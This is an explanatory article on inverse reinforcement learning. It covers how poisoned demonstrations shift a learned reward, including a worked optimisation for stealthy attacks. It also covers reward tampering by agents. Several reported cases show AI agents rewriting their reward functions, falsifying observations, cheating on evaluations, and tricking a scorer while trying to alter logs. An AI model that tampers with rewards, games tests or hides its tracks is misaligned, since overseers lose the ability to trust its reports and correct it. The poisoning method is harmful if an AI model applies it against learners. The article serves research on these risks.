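# Manipulating reward functions learned from demonstrations

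## How a machine infers a goal from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods for inferring a goal from examples of behaviour. A designer supplies demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of situations and actions that show how to do a task. The method returns a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each situation or action and so defines what an agent learns to seek. The designer then trains an agent to collect as much of that reward as possible. Because the goal is inferred from the demonstrations, anyone who can add or alter them has some influence over it. Researchers use the term demonstration poisoning for deliberate misuse of that influence. How much influence a person has depends on how the inference works.

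### Rewards, returns and policies

In a simple example, a robot moves on a grid of six cells, two rows of three. It starts in the bottom left cell and has to reach the bottom right one. The cell between them holds a puddle. The robot can go through the puddle in two moves or around it, along the top row, in four.

Formally, this is a Markov decision process (MDP). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of how economists and computer scientists infer preferences from behaviour, defines an MDP as a set of states (here the six cells), a set of actions (up, down, left, right), a transition rule P(s′ | s, a) for the probability of landing in state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function, and a discount factor γ that reduces rewards more the later they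 arrive. In this grid every move succeeds, and γ = 1 leaves later rewards at full value.

Suppose each move gives a reward of −1, entering the puddle adds a further −5, and reaching the goal adds 10. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, so the straight route returns 10 − 2 − 5 = 3 and the detour returns 10 − 4 = 6. A policy, written π(a | s), is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random. The best policy has the highest expected return, so here it takes the detour. Reinforcement learning is the search for the best policy, usually by trial and error.

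Much of the evidence on poisoning comes from toy worlds like this one. *Vulnerabilities in Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Demonstrations* (Alipanah, 2025) uses two: CliffWorld, where the path to the goal runs beside a row of hazardous cells, and Four Rooms, a larger navigation grid with a single hazard.

### Why infer a reward instead of writing one

The designer had to choose the penalty of 5 for the puddle. If the penalty were only 1, the straight route would return 7, and the same training would produce a robot that drives through water. In a six-cell grid the designer notices and corrects the number, but in harder tasks there may be no obvious number to correct. Driving is the usual example. Abbeel and Ng picked it because it is hard to write down exactly how a driver should trade off one goal against another. A reward that leaves something out can also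 cause problems that appear only after training. Alipanah gives the example of an agent that is told to clean a room and learns to hide the clutter.

People can often demonstrate a task even when they cannot specify its goal. In 2000, Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) formalised the problem of inferring a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Rawat and Rust describe a later application, a route-preference model for Google Maps with 360 million parameters, which its developers fitted to 110 million trips and which improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. As far as they know, it is the largest published use of IRL.

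Behavioural cloning is a simpler way to learn from demonstrations. It trains a policy by supervised learning to copy the demonstrated actions, with states as inputs and actions as labels, and never infers a reward. A bad demonstration therefore corrupts a cloned policy directly, whereas with reward inference it affects the policy only through the inferred reward. Cloned policies are known to drift, because a small mistake takes the agent into a state that no demonstration covers, where it makes a larger one. An agent with a reward function can work out what to do in an unfamiliar state, provided that the reward is right. Inferring the reward takes more computation, however, because the usual methods repeatedly solve a reinforcement learning problem while they search for it.

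### Maximum entropy IRL, step by step

Most IRL methods start by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of measured features:

R(s, a) = w · φ(s, a)

The vector φ lists the features of a state and action, and w holds the weights to infer. The grid needs three features: moves made, puddles entered, and goals reached. Summing them along a trajectory τ gives φ(τ) = (2, 1, 1) for the straight route and (4, 0, 1) for the detour. With weights w = (−1, −5, 10), the returns are again 3 and 6.

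The feature expectations of a policy, μ(π), are the average of φ(τ) over the trajectories that the policy produces. Because the reward is linear, the policy's expected return is w · μ(π), so two policies with the same feature expectations earn the same expected return whatever w is. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) bases its algorithm on this fact. The algorithm finds a policy that performs close to the expert under the expert's own reward function, even though it may never recover that function.

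Matching features leaves a choice open, though, since many mixtures of behaviour have the same averages. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, settled it with a principle from statistics: among all the probability distributions that fit the data, take the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most spread out. For trajectories in a world without random outcomes, that distribution is

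P(τ | w) = exp(w · φ(τ)) / Z(w)

where Z(w) is the sum of the numerator over all possible trajectories, so that the probabilities add up to one. Routes with equal reward are equally likely, and a route becomes exponentially more likely as its reward rises. An expert who sometimes takes a worse route no longer breaks the model, which had been the trouble with earlier "maximum margin" methods. Those look for a reward under which the expert beats every alternative by a clear distance, and with imperfect demonstrations there may be no such reward.

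The method then looks for the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. The slope of the log-likelihood with respect to w, averaged over demonstrations, turns out to be

μ_E − μ_w

that is, the expert's feature expectations minus the model's. If the demonstrations contain fewer puddles than the model predicts, the puddle weight goes down. The full algorithm is a loop:

1. Average the features over all the demonstrations to get μ_E, and start with weights at or near zero.
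2. Work backwards from the end of the task to compute a "soft" value for each state, V(s) = log Σ_a exp(R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)). This gives a policy, π(a | s) = exp(R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − V(s)).
3. Run that policy forwards from the start to find how often it visits each state, and add up the features to get μ_w.
4. Move the weights a little in the direction μ_E − μ_w.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the two sets of averages agree.

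In a simple example, the two routes are the only ones available and the puddle count is the only feature. (Ziebart and colleagues also limited their model to a fixed class of reasonably good paths, for speed.) Ten people demonstrate the task; nine go round and one goes straight through, so μ_E = 0.1. With a weight of zero, the model splits evenly between the routes and predicts 0.5 puddles per trip. Subtracting this prediction from μ_E gives −0.4, so with a step size of 1 the weight becomes −0.4. The model now predicts 0.40 puddles, the weight moves to −0.70, and the prediction falls to 0.33. With further updates, the weight converges to −ln 9, or about −2.2, where the model's odds of going round are nine to one.

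This loop uses the demonstrations only in step 1, where it averages their features. Any two sets of demonstrations with the same average features therefore lead to the same reward, however different the individual trips are.

When actions have uncertain results, entropy over whole trajectories includes the randomness of the world as well as that of the agent's choices, which makes the fitted model too risk-seeking. Causal entropy corrects this by counting only the randomness in the choice of action, given what the agent knows at the time. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) recommends it for any MDP with random transitions, and *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) applies it to games with very large populations of players. The classic algorithm needs a known transition rule and a state space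 small enough to list. Later methods avoid both requirements by using neural networks and sampling.

After the loop, the designer trains a new policy on the learned reward and puts that policy into use. Alipanah trains it from scratch with ordinary reinforcement learning and then scores it by the true reward. The new policy may not behave like the model inside the loop. In the grid, the fitted model goes through the puddle one time in ten, but an agent that maximises a reward of −2.2 per puddle never does. This training can therefore turn a tendency in the data into a strict preference, which is useful if the preference is right.

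The method works well when the demonstrations are honest. Ziebart and colleagues fitted it to more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, on a road network of over 300,000 segments, using 22 features such as road type and kind of turn. On trips held back from training, the model's most likely route overlapped with the driver's actual route for 78.8 per cent of the distance. The overlap was 75.3 per cent for a maximum margin model and 72.4 per cent for a model that picked the fastest route by expected travel time.

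### Many rewards fit the same demonstrations

Many different reward functions explain the same demonstrations equally well, so weights that predict a driver's routes well may not be the driver's own. This is called reward ambiguity, and it has several sources.

The crudest source of ambiguity is the zero reward, which makes every policy optimal, including the expert's. Any constant reward has the same defect when all trajectories have the same length. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) points out that a solver told only to find some reward consistent with the demonstrations may well return one of these, depending on how it breaks ties. Scaling also creates ambiguity. If every reward in the grid is doubled, the detour still scores higher, 12 to 6.

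Maximum entropy IRL partly solves both problems. With a zero reward, it predicts an even split between the routes, but the demonstrators split nine to one. Doubling the puddle weight changes the prediction to 81 to one, so the demonstrators' error rate in effect fixes the scale of the reward.

Potential-based shaping is harder to get rid of. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, called a potential, and define a new reward

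R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

where E[Φ(s′)] is the average potential of the state that follows. The agent receives the potential of each state as it enters and pays it back on leaving. Give the puddle a potential of 8 and every other cell zero, and the straight route looks like this:

| Move | Original reward | Change in potential | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start to puddle | −6 | +8 | +2 |
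| Puddle to goal | +9 | −8 | +1 |
| Whole route | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The detour avoids the puddle and still returns 6. Both routes return what they did before shaping, so no demonstration in this grid could tell the two rewards apart. Someone who read the shaped reward cell by cell would wrongly conclude that the robot is meant to seek out puddles, because stepping into one now earns 2. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that shaping and positive scaling together correspond exactly to multiplying the return by a positive constant and adding another constant. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) adds that rewards on transitions the agent can never reach may take any value.

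Rawat and Rust give an example in which the reward is the logarithm of the observed action frequencies. In the grid, this reward is −0.11 for going up from the start, −2.30 for going right, and zero for every later move along the two routes. It reproduces the demonstrations perfectly but contains nothing about puddles. An IRL method that returns such a reward has done no more than behavioural cloning.

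In practice, the designer narrows the set of possible rewards by choosing which features to include. A reward built only from move, puddle and goal counts cannot penalize the robot for leaving a puddle, which rules out the shaped reward in the table. Some ambiguity can remain. If the move count is restored alongside the puddle count and only two routes are available, the nine-to-one split requires only that twice the move weight minus the puddle weight equal 2.2. Weights of −1 per move and −4.2 per puddle satisfy this, but so do weights of +1.1 per move and 0 per puddle, which reward the robot for walking. Including longer routes would distinguish the two, because demonstrators who found each step rewarding would have taken longer routes, and none did.

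All these equivalences are guaranteed only in the world of the demonstrations. Rawat and Rust note that if the transition rule changes, two rewards related by shaping can lead to different behaviour.

### The good-faith assumption

One of the ten demonstrators went through the puddle. She may have been tired, or she may have wanted the robot to rust. The algorithm fits a weight of −2.2 in either case because it has no variable for a demonstrator's motive.

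Maximum entropy IRL deserves its reputation for tolerating bad demonstrations when the errors are random. The model treats a poor trajectory as a less likely choice by someone who wants the right thing. Suppose that a fifth of the demonstrators pick a route by tossing a coin. The share of puddle trips rises from 10 to 18 per cent, and the puddle weight weakens from −2.2 to −1.5. The weight stays negative unless everyone tosses a coin, because the share stays below one half. Enough demonstrators who deliberately walk through the puddle every time can push the share past one half and make the weight positive.

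Alipanah calls the missing premise good faith, meaning that the demonstrators may be clumsy but are trying to show the intended task. Under that premise, the likelihood method can treat how often a behaviour appears as evidence of its value. Kim and colleagues object that such methods tend to assign higher reward to whatever the demonstrations visit often, even when the behaviour is far from optimal. Their own method does not use likelihood. It takes a declared bound on how far from optimal each demonstrator may be, and keeps only the rewards under which every demonstrator stays within bounds. It handles demonstrators of differing skill, and can recover the right set of rewards even if none of them is near-optimal. But its guarantees assume that the declared bounds never rule out the true reward. A saboteur who declares himself an expert violates this assumption, so the method still needs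 the bounds to be declared in good faith, though it no longer needs good faith in the behaviour.

The entropy principle comes with a guarantee against an adversary, but only one who cannot alter the data. As the *Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains, choosing the highest-entropy distribution minimises the expected prediction loss when an opponent picks the true distribution from among those consistent with the data.

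### What a threat model has to specify

Attackers who can tamper with the data vary widely in capability, so a claim that an IRL method is "vulnerable" means little without a description of the attacker. Security researchers call this description a threat model. It covers who the attacker is, what they know, what they can change and what they want.

In Alipanah's threat model, an attacker contributes demonstrations alongside genuine experts, as could happen when a project collects data from open or unvetted sources. He wants the deployed policy to earn as little as possible under the true reward. The attack is white-box, meaning he knows the transition rule, the expert's true reward weights, and the expert's policy or demonstrations. He controls only a fraction δ of the data set, called the contamination share, so with δ = 0.1 and 1,000 demonstrations he supplies 100. He cannot alter the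 learning algorithm or the environment where the agent will later operate. To avoid notice, he must also keep his own feature expectations within a distance ε of the expert's, where ε is called the similarity budget.

Changing any of these changes the problem. For example, an attacker who wants a car to drive normally until it meets one rare road sign needs different demonstrations from one who wants general sabotage. A demonstrator might also mean no harm and just want a system that serves her own ends. Much of the earlier work on robustness concerns attackers who interfere with the agent's sensors or actions after training, and defences against them assume that the demonstrations are clean.

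Alipanah studies the worst case by assuming a white-box attacker, who knows the expert's exact weights. Few real saboteurs would know them, since people use IRL because nobody has written the weights down. An attacker who had to guess them could in principle do no more damage, and would probably do less.

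## How this differs from an agent tampering with its reward

In Alipanah's threat model, the attacker is a person, and the agent has no part in the attack. Researchers use the term reward tampering when the agent itself interferes with whatever computes its reward. A capable agent might do this if it finds tampering is the easiest way to earn a high reward. Either problem can leave a machine pursuing a goal its designer never intended, but their causes differ, so a design that prevents one may do nothing to prevent the other.

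### Intended, implemented and observed reward

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2019) distinguish three things that people usually call "the reward". The intended reward function is what the designer has in mind. The implemented reward function is what the running system contains, and it can change over time because the user corrects it or the agent interferes with it. The observed reward is the number the agent receives from the implemented function. If S_t is the state at time t, Θ_t is the implemented function's settings at that time, and Θ* is the intended function's settings, the agent observes R(S_t; Θ_t), while the designer cares about R(S_t; Θ*).

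An agent can earn a high observed reward and a low intended one without tampering, like the robot that drives through water because someone set the puddle penalty too low. Everitt and Hutter call this reward gaming, where the agent exploits a mistake in its objective without changing it. A tampering agent changes the objective, or the information that feeds it, so that the current state of the world counts as success.

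An agent can tamper with its reward in three ways. In reward-function tampering, it rewrites the implemented reward function, for instance by hacking the program that computes it. In feedback tampering, which is possible when human feedback trains the function, the agent manipulates the people who give the feedback or stops them from giving any. In input tampering, the agent leaves the function unchanged but falsifies its inputs. Everitt and Hutter imagine a self-driving car that discovers a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to have arrived, and stops driving.

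Their running example is a grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designer wants only diamonds there. Two settings, each +1 or −1, determine the reward for each rock and each diamond in the goal area. They start out reversed, with rocks at +1 and diamonds at −1. If the agent steps on the user's cell, the user corrects both settings. But each setting also has its own cell, and stepping on that cell flips the setting's sign. The best plan for an ordinary reinforcement learning agent is to get both settings to +1 and push everything into the goal area. With one rock and one diamond there, it observes a reward of 2, while the intended reward is 0.

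### The causal-diagram test

Everitt and Hutter draw a causal influence diagram to find out when an agent has a reason to tamper. The diagram uses squares for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the quantities it maximises and circles for everything else, with arrows from causes to effects. A decision can affect only variables downstream of it, and the agent gains only from changes that affect a reward. So a variable can become an instrumental goal, something worth influencing for the sake of something else, only if it lies on a directed path from a decision to a reward.

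In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, one such path runs from the agent's action through the positions of the objects to the reward. The designer wants the agent to use this path. Another runs from the action through the two settings to the reward, and an agent that uses it is tampering.

If every path from a variable to the reward passes through the agent's own later decisions, the agent's only reason to influence that variable is to learn something from it. This is usually harmless, though Everitt and Hutter point out that an agent could also learn about a user's preferences by forceful interrogation.

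*Agent Incentives* (2021) gives a version of this test that is sound and complete. If the graph has no suitable path, no model with that graph contains the incentive, and if it has one, at least one model does. A path therefore shows that an agent could gain from tampering, but not that it would in a particular system. For example, an agent whose reward function already gives every state the maximum reward has nothing to gain by changing it. The test also concerns what the best policy would do, whereas a trained agent's behavior depends on its training data, its algorithm and chance.

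### Judging plans by the current reward

A designer could try to prevent the agent from changing its reward function, but Everitt and Hutter doubt that this will keep working as agents become more capable. They prefer to remove the motive for tampering. One way, which they trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber, is to have the agent score every imagined future with its current reward function. The agent then gains nothing by flipping the settings, because it still scores the resulting pile of rocks and diamonds with the old settings. *The Veto Variable* (2026) repeats an earlier, similar result that self-modification is harmless when an agent evaluates futures with its current utility function.

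The result holds only if the reward function affects the world solely through the agent's own choices and scores states of the world, not the reward settings themselves. It also depends on how the agent plans. If the agent foresees that a new reward function would change its later actions, it has a reason to protect the old one. In the grid, such an agent stays away from the user and both settings, and gathers rocks for as long as it runs. Everitt and Hutter also describe an agent that plans as if its present self will control all its future actions. This agent has no reason to protect or change the settings. It passes the user, who corrects it, and it gathers diamonds.

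### Learning a reward while acting on it

Feedback is harder to deal with because it is supposed to change the reward function. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that learns its reward function and maximises it in the same lifetime. The paper describes a learning process as a rule, ρ, that uses a complete history of actions and observations to assign a probability to each candidate reward function. The history includes the agent's own actions, so those actions can affect which reward function it learns.

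Their example is a child who asks a parent for career advice. The child could learn either a banker reward function, worth 10 because banking is assumed to be the easy way to do well, or a doctor reward function, worth 1. The child asks one parent, who always gives a definite answer, and that answer determines which reward function the child learns. Whether the child can manipulate this process depends on what it believes about its parents beforehand.

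Suppose it believes that they agree, and that "both say banker" and "both say doctor" are equally likely. Asking either parent then reveals something that was true before the child opened its mouth. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process uninfluenceable. Formally, there has to be a rule η that assigns reward functions to environments μ, such that

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) P(μ | h)

for every history h. What the agent did and saw matters only as evidence about which environment it is in.

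Suppose instead that the parents answer independently, so that each of the four combinations has probability one quarter. Whichever parent the child asks, the chance of hearing "banker" is one half. The process is unriggable, because the expected reward function is the same whatever policy the agent follows. It is still influenceable, because in the world where the mother says "banker" and the father says "doctor", the child's choice of parent decides its career. No rule η fits that world. After the mother says "banker", the child is certain of banking without knowing the father's answer, so η would have to assign banking to this world. By the same reasoning, η would also have to assign medicine to it, because the father says "doctor".

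If the child knows in advance that the mother will say banker and the father doctor, the process is riggable, and the child asks its mother to get a reward of 10. Armstrong and colleagues remark that this is hardly learning at all.

An unriggable process can still lead to bad behavior. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides which side an agent plays at chess, and its reward is 1 if that side wins. Before the toss, the agent can choose to swap the two reward functions without swapping the sides, so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. Each function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But losing at chess is much easier than winning, so the agent swaps the functions and loses on purpose.

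A riggable process can also lead an agent to choose an action that is worse under every reward function it might learn. Suppose asking the mother takes 1 point off the reward for either career. The child still asks her, since 9 is more than the 1 it would get by asking its father. Yet asking her is worse by both standards, giving 9 instead of 10 for a banker and 0 instead of 1 for a doctor. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never gives up reward in this way, and that for any riggable process, some relabelling of the reward functions would make the agent do so.

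### The counterfactual remedy

Armstrong and colleagues explain their remedy with an envelope. If an agent is told to maximise whatever reward was written in the envelope an hour ago, it cannot influence that reward. If the instruction refers to what will be in the envelope an hour from now, the agent can write the message itself. The instruction can instead refer to what would have been in the envelope then if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write a message, but it learns nothing from doing so about what would otherwise have been there. The general method is to pick a harmless default policy and define the correct reward function as the one the learning process would have returned under that policy. This makes any learning process uninfluenceable.

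Armstrong and colleagues tested the recipe in a grid of twelve cells. The agent starts with its father one step west, its mother two steps east, money one step north and a stethoscope one step south. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1. The default policy walks to the mother, so her answer counts as the correct one. An ordinary agent updates on whichever parent it reaches first, and if it asks neither, its reward is an even mixture of the two functions. They trained both kinds of agent by Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method, and repeated each set-up 1,000 times. The table gives the values of the policies the agents learned.

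| What the agent believes | Ordinary agent, by its own estimate | Ordinary agent, by the correct reward | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Parents agree, either answer equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the top row, the ordinary agent already knows what its mother will say but has to walk over and hear it before the answer counts. In the next row, it goes straight for the money without asking, because the money is still worth half of 10 to it as long as it has not heard the word "doctor". It therefore fails by the correct standard. When the parents answer independently, it asks its father because he is nearer, and is wrong whenever the mother would have disagreed. In the bottom row, where the parents agree but the agent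 does not know their answer in advance, both agents ask the father and act on his answer.

This example is a very small world with two possible goals, and the mother is assumed to be right. Armstrong and colleagues also admit that a learning process which people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so a designer who wants an uninfluenceable process has to get a great deal right in advance, including definitions of "asking" and "parent" that a machine can use.

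### Evidence from current models

A diagram can show that an agent would benefit from tampering, but evidence that real systems do it has to come from experiments and incidents. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two studies of language models and finds a "weak positive signal". In one, by Denison and colleagues in 2024, models trained on a series of increasingly gameable tasks went on to rewrite their own reward functions without being trained to. They did so less than 1 per cent of the time in environments not used in training, but neither retraining them against gaming nor training them to be harmless eliminated the behaviour. The main doubt raised in the review is whether models would do this without such an artificial curriculum.

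In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested language models in text versions of some classic toy worlds, each with an observed reward and a hidden score for what the designer wanted. In a tomato-watering task where an agent can falsify its own view of the plants, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini averaged 13.26 on the observed reward and 3.41 on the hidden score, which Çağatan and Zhao call consistent with exploiting the observation channel. Across their experiments, further reinforcement learning on smaller models widened the gap between the two scores. However, the standard prompts did not tell the models what the task was, so some of these failures may be misunderstandings. When Çağatan and Zhao told one model the goal of a boat-race task, its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96, still well short of the 48.42 that another model reached without being told. In another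 world, one model earned a good safety score only because it mistook the shutdown tile for something to collect.

More recently, in June 2026, the evaluation organisation METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected rate of cheating than any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. METR also disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR was estimating how long a task, in human working time, the model could complete half the time. According to eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), the estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, though the higher figure is outside the range in which METR trusts the test. Buntz (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, on the day the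 model was released, that OpenAI's own documentation acknowledges instances of cheating.

Cheating in this sense need not involve tampering, since an agent can exploit a flaw in a test without altering anything. An incident in July 2026 came closer to tampering. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined how OpenAI agents that were being tested came to hack the company Hugging Face. In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents worked together for days to trick the scorer into accepting cheats, and that they tried to tamper with logs. Altering records to mislead a scorer is input tampering, or very near it. Nobody staged the incident to test for tampering, so it partly answers the doubt about artificial conditions. However, a test score is not necessarily the reward a model trains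 on, and one incident doesn't show how often agents tamper.

### Poisoning and tampering compared

The table sets reward tampering beside demonstration poisoning.

| | Demonstration poisoning | Reward tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | A person who supplies or alters demonstrations | The agent |
| When | Before the agent trains on the learned reward | While the agent acts, in training or in use |
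| Through which channel | The demonstrations, and through them the inferred reward | The reward function, the feedback that trains it, or its inputs |
| What incentive it needs | The attacker's; the agent needs none | A gain for the agent by its own objective |
| What remains afterwards | A wrong reward function that the agent pursues as its own | An altered reward process, and a motive to alter it again |

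In reward poisoning, an outsider changes the numerical rewards a learner receives. The outsider belongs with the demonstrator in the first row and the incentive row, even though the attack usually happens while the agent trains and its channel resembles the tampering agent's.

Poisoning and tampering require different repairs. If the designer can find the false demonstrations after a poisoning attack, she can delete them and fit the reward function again. The agent did not cause the attack and will not repeat it. After tampering, she can quickly restore the original reward function, but an agent with the same objective and opportunities has the same reason to tamper again.

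### A faithful learner still learns a lie

Removing the agent's motive to interfere does not protect against someone else's false demonstrations. This is an inference from the definitions above, not a theorem from either paper.

"Unriggable" and "uninfluenceable" both describe how the agent's own policy can affect the learned reward. A saboteur's actions are part of the environment, μ, rather than that policy. Suppose the parents agree that banking is right, and a neighbour pays both of them to say "doctor". The child still expects them to agree, and its learning process is still uninfluenceable. It asks the nearer parent, believes the answer and becomes a doctor. The counterfactual remedy does not help, because the bribed parents would have said the same if the child had never been switched on.

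In the usual IRL pipeline, people finish recording the demonstrations before the agent takes its first step, so the agent's actions cannot affect the reward it learns. This makes the inference uninfluenceable by default, but Alipanah attacks this same pipeline.

Scoring plans by the current reward can even make matters worse if that reward was learned from poisoned demonstrations. The rocks-and-diamonds example does not say why the reward settings start out wrong, but suppose poisoning is the reason. An agent that foresees how a correction would change its later behaviour will then avoid the user, which keeps the poisoned settings in place. An agent that plans as if its current reward will always guide its actions does not resist correction, but it still gathers rocks until somebody notices.

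Everitt and Hutter describe agents that treat human input as evidence about a fixed but unknown intended reward. Such an agent can discount a source it has reason to distrust. Suppose the child starts out undecided and thinks there is a one-in-five chance that someone has bribed both parents to say "doctor". Hearing "doctor" then leaves it five-sixths sure of medicine instead of certain. But this protection depends entirely on the one-in-five estimate, which the designer has to supply. The agent cannot learn it by watching how its choices turn out, because it never observes the intended reward. Everitt and Hutter give the case of a designer who assigns equal credibility to an expert and a fool, so the agent may consult both and average their answers. Maximum entropy IRL works in much the same way, since every demonstration counts equally in the average.

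### When the agent shapes the demonstrations

The two problems overlap when an agent can influence the people it learns from. Suppose the robot in the six-cell grid refits its puddle weight each month to the routes people walked. Honest walkers gave it a weight of −2.2, so it can earn at most zero, by going round. If it parks in the top row at busy times, most people have to walk through the water. Once nine in ten do so, a method that assumes both routes were open returns a weight of +2.2, and the robot earns 2.2 each time it drives through the puddle. These demonstrations have the same effect on the fitted weight as poisoned ones, although no demonstrator lied and no outsider took part.

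The remedies for tampering work here because the agent's own actions affect the data. A robot that judges the plan by its current weight of −2.2 sees no gain in making puddles rewarding. A designer could also have the robot learn from the routes people would have walked if it had stayed in its dock. *Agent Incentives* applies the same idea to a system that recommends content and earns reward for clicks. The system may gain by changing its users' opinions, since opinions affect clicks. If it instead earns reward for clicks predicted from users' original opinions, changing their opinions no longer helps it, but it still has a reason to show them what they like.

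Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL*, consider an agent that can influence every channel of feedback. The agent asks the user to approve or disapprove of actions that it picks separately from the action it is taking, so an action that corrupts the user's answers gains no special credit from the corruption. They show that this removes the incentive to tamper for a natural class of corruptions, and report that the method also works in complex 3D simulations.

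The problem is harder when several agents are learning together. *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* considers assistants that work alongside people and infer their goals from human feedback. One assistant may gain by changing the reward function that a second assistant infers, because the second will then behave differently. The first assistant still has this incentive if it judges plans by its current reward function, since the second assistant's behaviour is part of the world which that function scores. The second assistant faces an outside attacker, so having no motive to tamper does not protect it.

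## How a minority of false demonstrations shifts the learned reward

Maximum entropy IRL uses only the average features of the demonstrations, so an attacker who supplies some of them can change the learned reward only by moving that average. In the six-cell grid, honest walkers go through the puddle on 10 per cent of trips, which gives a puddle weight of −2.2. If a tenth of the demonstrations come from saboteurs who always walk through the puddle, the share of puddle trips rises to 19 per cent and the weight weakens to −1.45.

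Saboteurs like these are easy to spot. Alipanah, partly in joint work with Yash Vardhan Pant, asked how much harm an attacker can do while his demonstrations still resemble the expert's. Researchers in 2020 had considered users who mislead a learner to get a system that suits them better, but Alipanah's attacker only wants the system to fail. As in the threat model above, this attacker knows the environment and the true reward weights w*, supplies a share δ of the demonstrations, and keeps their average features within ε of the expert's.

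On a web page about the conference version, *Generating Malicious Demonstration Policies to Exploit Vulnerabilities in IRL*, Alipanah and Pant (2025) describe the attack as black-box, which normally means the attacker cannot see inside the system. The thesis calls it white-box, which fits better because the attacker needs w* to set up the calculation.

### The attacker's optimisation problem

The attacker wants a policy that earns as little true reward as possible within his similarity budget. Searching through policies directly is awkward because each early choice affects which later choices arise. Alipanah avoids this with a standard change of variables. Let x_t(s, a) be the probability that the attacker is in state s at step t and takes action a there. If 1,000 robots set off together in the six-cell grid and 100 of them moved right into the puddle, x_0(start, right) would be 0.1. Researchers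 call these numbers occupancy measures. The return and the feature expectations are both weighted sums of them, so the attacker's problem becomes

minimise Σ x_t(s, a) w* · φ(s)

where the sum runs over all steps, states and actions, subject to

- ‖Σ x_t(s, a) φ(s) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε
- Σ_a x_t(s, a) = Σ_s′,a′ P(s | s′, a′) x_{t−1}(s′, a′) for every state s and every step after the first
- Σ_a x_0(s, a) = p_0(s) for every state s
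- x_t(s, a) ≥ 0

The first constraint is the similarity budget, where the double bars mean straight-line distance. The second keeps the plan physically possible by requiring that the robots in a cell at step t got there by moves the environment allows. Without it, the attacker could plan for robots to be in the puddle at every step without ever moving there. The third constraint fixes where trajectories begin, with p_0(s) as the probability of starting in state s, and the last rules out negative probabilities.

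Alipanah chose straight-line distance partly because it encourages the attacker to make small changes to many features, which are harder to notice than one large change. Moving two features by 0.35 each uses about the same budget as moving one feature by 0.5.

The problem is convex, so a standard solver can find the best attack without stopping at a local optimum. The attacker then divides each x_t(s, a) by the total for its state and step to get the probability of each action there. The resulting policy depends on the step as well as the state, because the harm a move can do depends on how many moves remain. The attacker follows this policy to record as many false demonstrations as he needs. The calculation requires more computation as the number of states grows, and Alipanah considers it infeasible for large or continuous state spaces with current methods.

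In the puddle example, with the puddle count as the only feature and ε = 0.3, the solution is for the attacker to walk through the water on 40 per cent of his trips, compared with the expert's 10 per cent. At δ = 0.1, this raises the overall share of puddle trips to 13 per cent and weakens the weight to −1.9.

### From mixed features to lost return

This calculation minimises the return of the attacker's own demonstrations, although his goal is to make the learner do badly. Alipanah proves that the two aims coincide if the learner matches the average features of its data.

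A share 1 − δ of the data comes from the expert and a share δ from the attacker, so the average features are

μ_mix = (1 − δ) μ_E + δ μ_A

The fitting loop stops when the model's features equal this average, so, as Ziebart and colleagues note, the model earns the same return as the demonstrators whatever their true weights are. With honest data, this guarantees good performance. With poisoned data, it guarantees that the learner reproduces the attacker's share of the return too. Because true return is w* · μ,

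V(learner) = w* · μ_mix = (1 − δ) V(expert) + δ V(attacker)

On average, the learner does exactly as well as a robot that picks one demonstration at random before each trip and repeats it.

The attacker cannot change (1 − δ) V(expert), so his best option is to make V(attacker) as low as possible. He does not need to simulate the learning algorithm. He also does not need to know the contamination share δ in advance, because the same false demonstrations are best for every δ.

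A limit on the damage follows from this identity in one step. The learner loses

V(expert) − V(learner) = δ w* · (μ_E − μ_A)

and the product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths. The length of μ_E − μ_A is at most ε, so

loss ≤ δ · ε · ‖w*‖

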